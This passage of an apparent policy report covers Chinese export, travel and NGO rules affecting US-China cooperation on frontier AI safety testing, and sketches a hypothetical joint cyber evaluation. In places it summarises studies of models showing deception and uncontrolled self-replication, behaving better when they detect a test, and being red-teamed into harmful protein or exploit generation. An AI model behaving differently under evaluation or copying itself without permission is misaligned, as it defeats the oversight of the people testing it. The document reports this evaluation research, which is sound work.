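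Alibaba is a harder case, because it owns businesses abroad and is certainly an investor. If it sends a safety engineer to advise an unrelated foreign nonprofit, Article 13 could apply if read literally, because its ban on certain transfers by investors is not expressly limited to transfers made in the course of investing. Reed Smith (2026), an international law firm, reads the article as governing transfers connected with investors' overseas investment activities. That seems the better reading, since the regulation is about outbound investment. Alibaba's lawyers might still prefer an official answer before it sends the engineer.

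Cooperation can also turn into investment. If a Chinese university pays for part of a new testing centre in Singapore and gets the right to appoint some of its managers, it has arguably acquired management rights abroad. Article 13 would then restrict what the university's staff could teach there.

For most researchers, it makes little difference whether Order 837 applies. The catalogue and the Export Control Law cover people even if they make no investments, and Article 14 leaves those rules in force. A professor who teaches a restricted method abroad without a licence may break the technology-export regulations even if Order 837 does not apply. Order 837 adds penalties for investors and gives nervous university administrators a list of activities to look for in any foreign project.

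### Order 841: purposes, invitations and exit bans

Only a few of Order 841's 19 articles concern technology. The government's English announcement, Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026), focused on safety alerts for tourists and said only that the order "refines restrictive measures".

Article 3 requires travellers to give truthful reasons for their trip and makes the writer of an invitation letter responsible for its accuracy. The writer must also help immigration officers check the letter. Officers can refuse travel documents to someone who gives false information, or stop that person at the border. Song and Guan treat such a refusal as separate from a formal exit ban. The article sets no penalty for the letter's writer, and a nonprofit in California would be hard to punish anyway, so the invited scientist bears most of the risk. A careful host would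 state the real subject, the organiser and who is paying, and make sure someone can answer an officer's questions on the day of the flight.

Under Article 5, foreigners who lie in a visa application or on arrival can now be barred from China for one to five years. Previously, officials usually just refused the visa, according to Zhou (2026) in *China's new exit and entry regulation*. An American evaluator who writes "tourism" on the form and then runs a testing workshop in Shanghai risks such a ban.

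Article 4 sets out three grounds for banning a Chinese citizen from leaving.

| Ground | Who decides | Length of the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative detention for fraudulently obtaining travel documents or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | Six months to three years after the penalty |
| Unlawful or criminal activity abroad that endangers national security and interests | A State Council department or a provincial government | Six months to three years after returning |
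| Breaking rules on export control or technology trade, in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | MOFCOM or another State Council department | No stated limit |

The technology ground most directly threatens people who test models. For example, MOFCOM could ban an engineer from travelling for emailing a restricted tool for finding software flaws to a foreign partner without a licence. The ministry would have to think that the transfer might endanger technological security, but the article doesn't require it to show actual harm. Skipping the new registration for a listed AI technology might also count as a violation. Hamamoto observes that the ministry in charge of export control makes the decision, so the article works as an enforcement tool for export rules even though it appears in a travel regulation.

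The second ground could affect a scientist who discloses something sensitive at a meeting abroad. It doesn't mention a conviction, and a provincial government can act once a Chinese embassy or similar body has verified the facts. The scientist would learn of the problem only after coming home.

Article 6 gives some protection by requiring the authority that imposes a ban to tell the person in writing the facts, reasons and legal basis for it, and how to challenge it. But the authority may withhold notice if giving it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or "similar matters". An engineer could therefore first learn of a ban at the airport, as Hamamoto suggests, where immigration officers will say only what the deciding authority has told them to. Technology cases by definition involve some kind of national security, so officials could use the exception routinely.

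### Whether a job is enough for a ban

*In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), by Han Kun lawyers Song and Guan, argues that a job alone can't justify an exit ban. The wording of Article 4 supports this reading, since working for DeepSeek is not a violation.

Other lawyers worry about how much the wording leaves undefined. Zhou warns companies about the lack of a time limit and the exception to the notice requirement. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) says that Orders 837 and 841 together give officials an express legal basis for restricting travel in technology-export cases. CMS expects Chinese companies to become more cautious. "May endanger" is a low standard, and the article also applies to violations of unnamed "other regulations".

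The stronger objection to Han Kun's reassurance comes from the older law that the firm itself cites. Article 12(5) of the Exit and Entry Administration Law lets State Council departments bar citizens from leaving if their departure may endanger national security or interests, even without any violation. An official who believes a leading engineer's knowledge is vital to the country could argue that the departure itself is the danger. The ban would then rest mostly on the engineer's occupation, though officials would cite national security.

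Bloomberg's reports of approval requirements for selected AI staff are consistent with that approach, since officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country. None of the reports says that officials used Article 12(5) or issued formal bans. On paper, an engineer under a formal ban is in a slightly better position than one waiting for an unpublished approval, because Order 841 provides for written reasons for a ban unless an exception applies.

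### Foreigners on Chinese sanctions lists

On August 5, 2026, MOFCOM put seven American organisations on its countermeasures list, which bars organisations and individuals in China from dealing or cooperating with them. CMS describes the seven as active in advanced technology and says that one is an NGO, but doesn't name it. If a foreign AI safety group were on the list, a joint test with it would be unlawful even with a police filing and an export licence. Article 5 of Order 841 also allows China to refuse visas or entry to foreign individuals on such lists.

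Foreigners in China can also face exit bans. The Jerusalem Post reported that two decrees on supply-chain security, issued in April 2026, let officials stop employees of foreign companies from leaving if their employer helps enforce foreign sanctions against China. A university researcher on a short visit is an unlikely target, but an employee of an American AI company that refuses service to a sanctioned Chinese lab has more reason to ask a lawyer before travelling.

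### Implementing rules and first cases

The Japanese news agency Kyodo reported the day before Order 841 took effect that companies were wary and that nobody knew how officials would apply the technology ground. Hamamoto checked again on November 6 and found no implementing rules from MOFCOM and no reported case of a ban. The order had been in force for only seven weeks, and some of the violations it covers would take longer to investigate.

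Exit bans could also exist without anyone reporting them. The authorities don't have to publish their decisions, and an engineer who hopes to get permission to travel later has little reason to talk to a journalist. The first public evidence may come from a company's stock-exchange filing, a court challenge or relatives abroad.

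## What Chinese labs and academics have shared about model testing since 2023

While officials tightened the rules, Chinese scientists published more about how they test AI models. Most of this work covers models that anyone can already use. Developers have disclosed much less about their pre-release test results, which foreign evaluators most want to know.

Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of advanced models in the six months to May 2024, up from about six a month in the seven months before. The count covers all safety research with substantial Chinese authorship, so only some of the papers are about testing. Concordia noticed that testers were paying more attention to chemical and biological misuse, whereas earlier work had focused on bias and offensive language.

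### Tests by Chinese laboratories

Shanghai AI Laboratory has published some of the broadest results. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) reported tests of recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, self-replication, collusion between models, and AI research that escapes human control. The lab sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model crossed a red line, the lab's term for an unacceptable outcome, but some reasoning models reached the yellow zone for deception and self-replication.

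The lab's February 2026 update, version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, added harder cyber scenarios and ways to reduce the risks. It covers five areas but leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion, and its summary gives no reason for this. The lab may have had nothing new to report, or may have thought the biological results too sensitive to publish.

The lab also tested whether AI agents would copy themselves without permission. According to Concordia's newsletter *AI Safety in China #23*, the researchers put 21 models in situations where copying might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in a system's workload. More than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. Yet in the July 2025 report, most models were in the green zone for that risk. Both results can be right because the tests differed, but a foreign partner who saw only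 the scores would have trouble interpreting either.

Other teams have studied whether such tests can be trusted. Researchers at Fudan University gave models hints that they were being evaluated and read the models' written reasoning for signs that they had noticed. More capable models were more likely to behave better when they recognised a test, according to *AI Safety in China #21*. Foreign evaluators face the same problem, so this is an obvious subject for cooperation. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) provides further tests for severe risks, but its 21 authors all have posts at Chinese institutions.

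### Papers and standards with foreign co-authors

Chinese and American academics have tested models together, even on a sensitive subject. In 2025, researchers from Peking University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Zhejiang University, Stanford and Princeton published SafeProtein, a method for red-teaming protein-generating AI models. They built a benchmark from 429 known toxins and viral proteins and tested whether the models would reproduce harmful proteins. Up to 70 percent of attacks succeeded, according to *AI Safety in China #23*. The team worked on widely used models and known proteins, so it didn't need a company's unreleased models or records.

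In another 2025 paper, researchers at Hong Kong Polytechnic University and Carnegie Mellon University found that methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge often only suppress it, and a little retraining brings it back. This matters for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. However, Hong Kong has its own legal system, so the paper is weak evidence of what a mainland team could do.

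Companies from both countries have also worked on common test methods, which requires much less trust than showing a competitor the test results. In April 2024 the World Digital Technology Academy, a nonprofit set up under a UN framework, released two standards for testing the security of generative AI. According to *The State of AI Safety in China*, the people who wrote or reviewed them came from Baidu, Tencent, OpenAI, Anthropic and NIST, among others, and employees of the Chinese company Ant Group wrote most of one standard.

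### What companies promised and disclosed

The clearest published example of outside testing before a release comes from Z.ai, a Beijing developer formerly called Zhipu AI. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company released its GLM-5.3 model in stages because of its possible harmful uses. Selected security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.ai then gave more people access and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Concordia and Z.ai staff wrote the framework, so this is partly the company's account of its own conduct. The framework doesn't name the partners, indicate whether any were foreign, or report what they found.

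Z.ai disclosed less about GLM-5.2, which it released in June 2026. It published coding scores, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company had reported no results on cyber abilities, agent security or the strength of safeguards. Z.ai may have run such tests and kept the results private, or it may never have run them.

| Example | What the testers examined | What they made public | What is missing |
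|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory, February 2026 | Five severe risks | Results and proposed remedies | Biological and chemical risks, which it tested in 2025 |
| SafeProtein, 2025 | Models that generate proteins | Method, benchmark and success rates | No obvious gap |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Coding and other abilities | Scores and model weights | Results on cyber abilities, agent security and safeguards |
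| Z.ai, GLM-5.3, 2026 | Safety before the weight release | The order of the release steps; later the weights | Partners' names and findings, in the framework's account |

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, promised to conduct red-teaming and be open to external oversight. AI Frontiers describes the text as closely modelled on the commitments that AI developers from several countries made at a Seoul summit that May. The Seoul signatories promised to publish frameworks explaining how they assess severe risks and when they would hold back a model. The July 2025 version of the Chinese commitments put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation.

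There is little public evidence of compliance with the December commitments. In October 2025, AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese companies that signed in Seoul had fulfilled the promises they made there, and that compliance elsewhere was patchy too. Zhipu was one of the Seoul signatories, so the 2026 framework is some progress. It sets out risk thresholds and recommends that developers test what an attacker could do by retraining a model. But it is mostly guidance for developers generally, and Zhipu would still have to show that it follows the advice.

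Some people inside the companies want more openness. Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek co-wrote a 2025 article in *Science* that urged Chinese developers to be "more transparent and evidence-based" about their safety measures.

The Chinese government receives more information about model testing than the public does. National standards on generative AI took effect in November 2025. They are officially voluntary, but in practice companies must submit documents that include their evaluation datasets when they register a service. *AI Safety in China #21* explains that the standards cover 31 risks, such as discrimination and violations of "core socialist values". An early preparatory document mentioned deception, self-replication and weapons, but the drafters removed that passage. A company can therefore do all the testing its regulator expects without testing for the dangers that most worry foreign safety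 groups.

### American tests without Chinese help

CAISI has tested several Chinese models since 2025. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on servers it rented.

CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the difference came from the choice of tests. CAISI used some private tests and chose its set before seeing the results. On a test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

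In tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it refused none of the ten tasks that asked it to build working attacks on part of the Chrome browser. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than American models did, but publicly known methods of hijacking an AI agent never worked on it.

In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Beijing developer Moonshot, before the company released the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes published the results a week after the model's launch and don't mention any help from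 Moonshot.

Chinese developers have some reason to be wary of CAISI as a partner. CAISI announced its 2025 tests of DeepSeek's models under a headline about "shortcomings and risks" and warned that the models' security flaws and censorship might endanger US national security. A developer that expects similar treatment gains little by sharing extra material.

### What Chinese partners could add

CAISI's reports also show the limits of testing a model without the developer's help. CAISI tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because that seemed to be the version Z.ai gives its own users, which Z.ai could easily have confirmed or corrected. GLM-5.2's scores would have been 5 to 10 percent lower if CAISI hadn't had the wording Z.ai used for mathematics questions, which the company had published. The two governments could run only a small selection of cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how the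 model was hosted.

Safeguards are particularly hard to compare from outside. CAISI tested American models with their developers' additional filters in place, but it ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that Z.ai's online service might give different results. The comparison shows what someone can do with downloaded weights, but it may underestimate the protections on the service most people use, which a joint test could also measure.

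The strongest reason to cooperate early on open-weight models is that a developer can't take back weights people have downloaded. Tse and colleagues therefore want auditors to have full access before a release and to test versions retrained to be harmful, as an attacker might do. Foreign evaluators can run these tests after the weights are public, but by then they can only warn people.

Developers also know about failures that never appear in a final report, such as a safeguard that stopped working after a routine update. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort serious AI incidents into four levels of severity and call on companies to report them to regulators. The guidelines mostly cover leaks, cyberattacks and illegal content, and give foreign safety groups no access to the reports. The travel limits on company staff also make it harder for foreign researchers to hear about such failures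 informally.

### Hosts, venues and go-betweens

Most meetings between Chinese and foreign safety researchers fit the legal limits reasonably well, whether or not the organisers intended this. *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li's runner-up essay in a 2026 contest, lists many of them. In March 2026 the Safe AI Forum, an American group, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare rules for advanced models. A Chinese university that hosts and pays for such a visit can often use a simpler police procedure, at least in Beijing.

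The Safe AI Forum also runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which have been held in Beijing, Shanghai, Venice and twice in England since October 2023. At the Beijing meeting, scientists from both countries agreed on five "red lines" for AI, including self-replication without human control. In April 2025, Singapore hosted a conference that produced a list of research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. The Overseas NGO Law doesn't cover meetings abroad, but these are harder for company engineers to attend.

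Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing their tools. AI Frontiers reports that Shanghai AI Laboratory used Inspect, free testing software from UK AISI, for its 2025 evaluations. CAISI, a US government office, also uses Inspect, so it and the Shanghai lab share some of their methods without having signed anything with each other.

Concordia AI is the most visible go-between. It works with Shanghai AI Laboratory and Z.ai in China, and with foreign bodies such as the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. In July 2026 it co-hosted a workshop on open-weight models in Shanghai with FAR.AI, an American safety nonprofit, and it held another in Paris the same year. The Shanghai workshop would not have met Peking University's conditions for guest visits, because a foreign nonprofit co-hosted it. The framework from these discussions doesn't explain how the organisers dealt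 with the police filing rules.

In the framework, Concordia calls itself a "mission-driven, independent social enterprise" and names no funders. Its funding matters legally because of the rules on money from foreign nonprofits, and politically because Chinese officials may suspect an organisation with foreign donors and American officials may suspect one with state money. Publishing a list of donors and clients would let both sides judge for themselves, but it could also give hostile officials names to investigate.

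Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, began a dialogue in 2019 that has met twelve times and produced a shared glossary of AI terms. A China Focus essay says that two private foreign organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, fund the dialogue. The essay also names Open Philanthropy, an American funder, among the main supporters of such exchanges in general. None of this comes from the organisers themselves, and it doesn't show who paid for any particular meeting in China.

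### The dispute over causes

Observers disagree about why so few test results pass between the two countries and whether cooperation is shrinking. Sidel's work on foreign nonprofits suggests that Chinese law and politics stopped most of the exchange that foundations used to support. Li argues in China Focus that joint research on AI governance has intensified since 2025, despite worse relations between the governments. They are mostly describing different kinds of cooperation. Meetings, glossaries and lists of priorities have continued, but they don't require a company to reveal how its unreleased model failed a test.

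Chinese law can explain some of the reluctance to share private logs and unreleased models. It is a weaker explanation for why Z.ai published GLM-5.2's coding scores but no safety scores, because most test scores can lawfully leave China. The company may have worried that officials would treat an alarming cyber score as sensitive. It may equally have worried about customers and investors, as it has been listed in Hong Kong since January 2026. American developers also prefer to publish favourable results, although several have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release.

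US policy is another cause. AI Frontiers expected the sanctions on BAAI to discourage even lawful contact. In its 2025 AI plan, the US government also told agencies to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies, as China Focus notes. China's ambassador in London complained about Britain too, warning in May 2025 that "overstretching" national security could harm scientific cooperation.

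Alternatively, Chinese developers may have few results to share because they have done little testing for severe risks, such as whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. AI Frontiers judged in 2025 that Chinese testing for such risks was much less developed than British and American work. The national standards support this view, since they don't require these tests. Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports are evidence against it, but only for state-backed labs.

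The timing suggests that law isn't the only influence on how much Chinese labs disclose about testing. If it were, disclosure should have fallen in 2026, when China tightened its rules on technology exports and travel. Yet that year Z.ai described more outside testing for GLM-5.3 than CAISI had found in its material on GLM-5.2. Z.ai is only one company, and its close work with Concordia may make it unusual.

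The public record alone can't separate these causes. Two teams may exchange results without disclosing it, and a lab that publishes nothing may be obeying an instruction, protecting a product or not testing. Interviews would help, but nobody seems to have published a survey of Chinese evaluators about why they share or withhold results.

### Official talks as political cover

The Chinese and American governments held a dialogue on AI in May 2024 and then let it lapse. They resumed in September 2026, when Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed AI at trade talks in New York, according to Wallstreetcn. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) described this as the first AI dialogue within the trade consultations. MOFCOM, which announced the talks, also controls China's technology exports.

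Later that month President Trump and President Xi agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. They are nearly identical, except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November. Neither statement mentions scientists, nonprofits or joint tests.

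Model testing came up more directly on November 10, when Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the following week. On November 24 the Chinese news outlet Caixin published Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the governments should discuss next. A caption in the commentary still gave November as the date of the next exchange, with no mention of it having taken place.

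A professor who wants to discuss test methods with an American colleague can now point out that both governments consider AI risk a proper subject for talks, which may help persuade a nervous university office to approve a visit. But the talks have not changed the rules on foreign nonprofits, data or secrets, and MOFCOM proposed its new export controls on AI three weeks after the September summit. The talks have not visibly protected individual scholars either. China was still holding Youlin Chen and Min Zin when Trump left Shenzhen.

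## A joint model test under the rules of December 2026

Suppose a US nonprofit, a public university in Beijing and a private Chinese lab want to find out how much the lab's next model would help someone carry out a cyberattack. The nonprofit depends on foundation grants, publishes policy papers as well as test results, and has no office in China. The university follows the procedure that Peking University published in 2020. The lab expects to release the model's weights in autumn 2027 but wants outside testers to see the model first. The partners plan to work from April 1 to June 30, 2027.

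The hypothetical partners don't have to invent a method. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine members of the international network of AI safety institutes tested AI agents together. China and the United States were not among the nine. In the cyber part, Britain, the European Union and Australia ran the same two public tests on the same two models, and Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. Both models were open, so no developer had to give the testers special access. The network also used two open-weight models in an earlier exercise, which included more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts. The partners would be attempting something harder than these friendly governments did.

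### Agreeing the plan and paying for it

The institutes settled most details in advance. They chose Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, which has 79 tasks and proved much easier. The model got ten attempts at each task, with a command line, Python and up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the model's answers or the tools it could use.

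The Beijing partners need a similarly detailed plan for the police. After its own offices approve the test, the university must file it with the police as a temporary activity under the Overseas NGO Law. The agreement should describe the lab's part. The filing is due by March 17, 15 days before the test starts, but the university's offices have no deadline for their approvals, so the paperwork should begin in December. The main uncertainty is whether the testers can change anything after they start. Peking University requires new approvals for any change, so the filing should list every variation the partners might want to try.

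Export licensing could change this order. If the October draft of the technology-export catalogue becomes final and the plan includes an unpublished tool on the restricted list, the lab would need a letter of intent before the partners negotiate the plan. Automatic licences should be quick, but the commerce ministry hasn't said whether they remove the need for this letter.

The nonprofit's money has to go into the university's account with the finance office's approval, and the police also need the budget by March 17. If the lab covers its own computing costs, officials will find it harder to argue that a foreign nonprofit is subsidising a commercial product. The main uncertainty is how officials would treat free computing time or credits, which the law doesn't mention.

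### Questions and attack tools

Anyone in Beijing can download Cybench without official approval. The institutes used a version that CAISI had put online. The nonprofit can also send its private questions to Beijing without a Chinese export licence, but it can't stop state security officers from copying them there.

Questions written in Beijing need a secrecy review. The university's reviewers will probably approve the questions if the targets are invented networks, though they have no fixed deadline for reviewing ordinary material. If the reviewers suspect that a question is secret, a decision from the secrecy administration could take up to 20 working days. The partners should leave copies of real company networks out of the test.

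The attack software is the most uncertain item. Under the draft catalogue, an unpublished tool for finding flaws might need a licence from MOFCOM, and one for generating malware might be banned from export. According to Xinhua, the ministry's spokesperson justified the ban partly by the danger that "non-state actors" might get the technology. The spokesperson presumably meant criminals and terrorists, but taken literally, the term also covers a US nonprofit.

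The ministry also said in written answers to reporters that the controls don't cover products made with a listed technology. By that logic, a score produced with a restricted tool could leave China even if the tool could not. The partners can avoid the question by using only published tools.

### Access to the unreleased model

The lab needs no export licence if the nonprofit only sends the model questions over the internet. Before letting the nonprofit install a listed model in California, the lab would have to register, and it would also need a licence once the draft takes effect. An exporter can combine several technologies on one MOFCOM registration form if it is sending them to the same recipient at the same time.

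As a middle course, the lab could host the model in Singapore, keep control of the weights and let the nonprofit's engineers test it there. The ministry's spokesperson told reporters that a company installing a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad could get an automatic licence, because the risk is relatively controllable. It is unclear whether such a licence would let the engineers examine the model's internal workings.

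Even online access may be politically difficult, since officials reportedly met with leading developers in July 2026 to discuss limiting it. The talks also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and American models such as Anthropic's Mythos had increased officials' concern, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). A lab that knew of these talks would probably ask officials before giving an American group access, but no published rule specifies which office to ask or how long to wait.

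Online access would meet the minimum for a credible outside test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a standard that calls for at least open-ended query access, and ideally access to the model's internals. Testers also need enough computing power and time, and freedom to choose their methods and present the results. In this case, the lab should also supply a version that doesn't refuse dangerous requests. Otherwise, a low score may only reflect safeguards that an attacker could remove after the autumn release.

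### Logs, scores and serious flaws

With 119 tasks and ten attempts at each, the partners would produce 1,190 logs at a single setting, some perhaps 2.5 million tokens long. The partners wouldn't need the CAC's approval to exchange these logs if the material is invented and officials haven't declared it important data. But the university's secrecy reviewers would have to check what its staff send abroad, and they can't read that much text. They might accept a sample and a software search for real names and addresses, or they might refuse the whole set. They would probably approve a one-page table of scores more easily, unless the scores were alarming.

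If the nonprofit tests the model online, the answers reach California before anyone in Beijing can review them. The reviewers would have to rely on checking the questions beforehand.

This matters most if the model finds an unknown flaw in another company's real software. The 2021 flaw rules let the Chinese partners tell the software's maker but not the nonprofit. They also give the lab two days to report a flaw in its own product to the industry ministry. It is unclear whether the lab has broken the rules if its model sends details of a flaw to California before anyone in Beijing has read the answer.

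The partners can reduce this risk by using invented targets that are cut off from the internet. They can also agree that whoever finds a real flaw reports it first to the maker, and tells the other partners only after the maker has fixed it and the details are public. The two governments' new channel for AI incidents is unlikely to help, since neither has announced a role in it for labs or nonprofits.

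### Meeting and publishing

The partners want to compare results in Beijing in June. If the police filing lists the meeting, they don't need a separate filing for it. The lab's engineers need no exit approval, and the Americans must state the real purpose of the trip in their visa applications. The main uncertainty is the visitors' safety, since a police receipt wouldn't protect them from an espionage investigation.

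Before publication, the paper needs another secrecy review, and the partners must leave out unfixed flaws and tools for exploiting them. The review has no fixed deadline, but the university must report on the whole activity to the police by July 30. The main uncertainty is how officials would react to an alarming result.

The lab will also want a say in what the partners publish. Adan and colleagues consider an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can report their findings without undue influence from the developer. The lab could reasonably check a draft for errors and trade secrets, but it shouldn't be able to block publication of a bad score. The institutes' report identifies the models only by letters. Doing the same here might reassure the lab, but it would also prevent customers from learning which model was dangerous.

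### What the partners can share

The table covers the case where the university has completed the police filing. Entries that depend on the October draft could change when the government issues the final catalogue.

| Group | Item | Condition or problem |
|---|---|---|
| Usually shareable | Public tests, published tools and agreed settings | None beyond the filing |
| Usually shareable | Summary scores on invented targets | The university checks them for secrets first |
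| Usually shareable | Published papers and weights | The export controls don't cover them |
| Shareable after approval | New questions and logs about invented targets | Secrecy review; removal of any real flaws |
| Shareable after approval | Online access to the unreleased model | The lab's consent; officials may object informally |
| Shareable after approval | Unpublished weights to run abroad | Registration now if listed; licence under the draft |
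| Shareable after approval | Unpublished tools for AI-assisted flaw discovery | Licence under the draft |
| Shareable after approval | Real user conversations | Users' consent, and possibly a contract or security assessment |
| Legally risky or barred | Undisclosed flaws in other companies' software | Only the maker may receive them |
| Legally risky or barred | Attack prompts that still work on a Chinese model | They may count as undisclosed flaws |
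| Legally risky or barred | Unpublished technology for generating and mutating malware with AI | Banned under the draft |
| Legally risky or barred | Logs from copies of real power, government or military networks | Secrecy and espionage law |

### Changing one fact at a time

If the lab had already published the weights, the nonprofit could test the model in California without a police filing, an export licence or any contact with China. If the nonprofit still wanted help from Beijing, the filing, secrecy review, flaw rules and travel limits would still apply. Either way, the test would come too late to warn the lab before release.

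This option depends on Chinese developers continuing to publish weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing hasn't decided how to balance openness and control. In a July speech, President Xi encouraged open source but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. The registrations by DeepSeek and MiniMax suggest that officials still accepted open releases in October.

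A US university could probably work with the Chinese university without a police filing, because Article 53 exempts exchanges between schools. The exemption doesn't clearly cover the lab. The lab would be safer supplying the model to the Chinese university under a domestic contract than signing the international agreement. The project would still need the Chinese university's own approvals and have to follow the rules on data, flaws, secrets, exports and travel.

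If CAISI were the foreign partner, the Overseas NGO Law wouldn't apply, but the Chinese partners might need official approval to send any data and would run a greater risk under espionage law. It is also unclear which Chinese body could take responsibility for the test. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight government and military bodies with an interest in the subject, as well as CnAISDA, but argues that Beijing still has no body clearly empowered to evaluate frontier AI risks. The partners would probably need an agreement between the two governments first.

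Without foreign money, the finance office would have nothing to approve and officials would have less reason to suspect the nonprofit's donors. The university would probably still have to file, since an unpaid project can count as an activity. Peking University's simpler procedure for guests wouldn't help, because a joint test needs a cooperation agreement.

Holding the June meeting in Singapore would spare the Americans the risk of detention in China. The meeting would not need a police filing, but the testing in Beijing still would. The professor would need the university's approval to travel, and the lab's engineers might need the government's, judging by Bloomberg's reports. Export licensing would still apply to any restricted technology that the Chinese participants explained in Singapore.

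### Tests that disclose less

In the simplest alternative, each side would run the same public test at home and share only summary scores. The lab would test its new model, and the nonprofit would test an American one. No weights, private questions or logs would cross the border. The police might still expect a filing if the partners announced a joint project.

Under this design the partner sees only the scores, which would have left out much of what the institutes found. On Cybench, one model used up its tokens in about 81 percent of its failures, yet doubling its limit hardly improved its results. The other model used up its tokens in only 19 percent of its failures and usually gave up early.

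The loss of trust is even greater, because the nonprofit couldn't tell whether the lab had tested the model it planned to release, or whether it had trained the model on the public answers. In a brief on verifying frontier AI, the United Nations (2025) warned that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

The partners could check their equipment by first running the same open-weight model in both countries. The institutes ran similar baseline tests to make sure their set-ups matched. If the scores in Beijing and California were similar, later gaps would be less likely to come from differences in equipment. The partners would have to allow for chance, since on Intercode the institutes' two models solved 49 and 57 percent of the tasks on some attempts but not on others. Five attempts per task would probably be enough, because the institutes found that ten reduced the uncertainty only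 slightly more. This check wouldn't show whether the lab was honest about its unreleased model.

Each side could also read its own logs and send the other a count of what went wrong. The institutes looked for problems such as repeated actions, giving up early, badly formed commands and faults in the test computers. The partner could use the counts to understand a score without learning an attack method, but would have to trust whoever did the counting. Counts can also differ when everyone is honest. In the institutes' separate tests on fraud and data leaks, AI judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 percent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. Human reviewers also sometimes disagreed with each other about the same log.

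Alternatively, the university could run the nonprofit's private questions in Beijing and return only the scores. If the university kept the questions from the lab, the nonprofit could be more confident that the lab hadn't trained on the answers. But the nonprofit couldn't follow up a surprising answer, and it would have to trust a university that Chinese officials supervise. Adan and colleagues distinguish control over running a test from control over its design. They found that the institutes leading each of the network's three joint exercises also ran the models.

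Technical checks could replace some of this trust. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (amodo) recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check, while weights, data and test questions stay private. For example, the lab could publish a digital fingerprint of the model file before the test. After the autumn release, anyone could confirm that the released file was the same and repeat the public test on it. The fingerprint wouldn't show why the model failed, and outsiders couldn't repeat the test before the release. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses approaches based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and cautions that some methods are more mature than others.

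The three partners could sensibly begin by testing the same open-weight model in both countries, since this requires no access to the new one. The lab could then publish a fingerprint of the new model and exchange scores. Online access could follow if officials gave the lab a clear answer. Without one, the nonprofit would have only the lab's own scores before the release, but it could check them once the weights were public.
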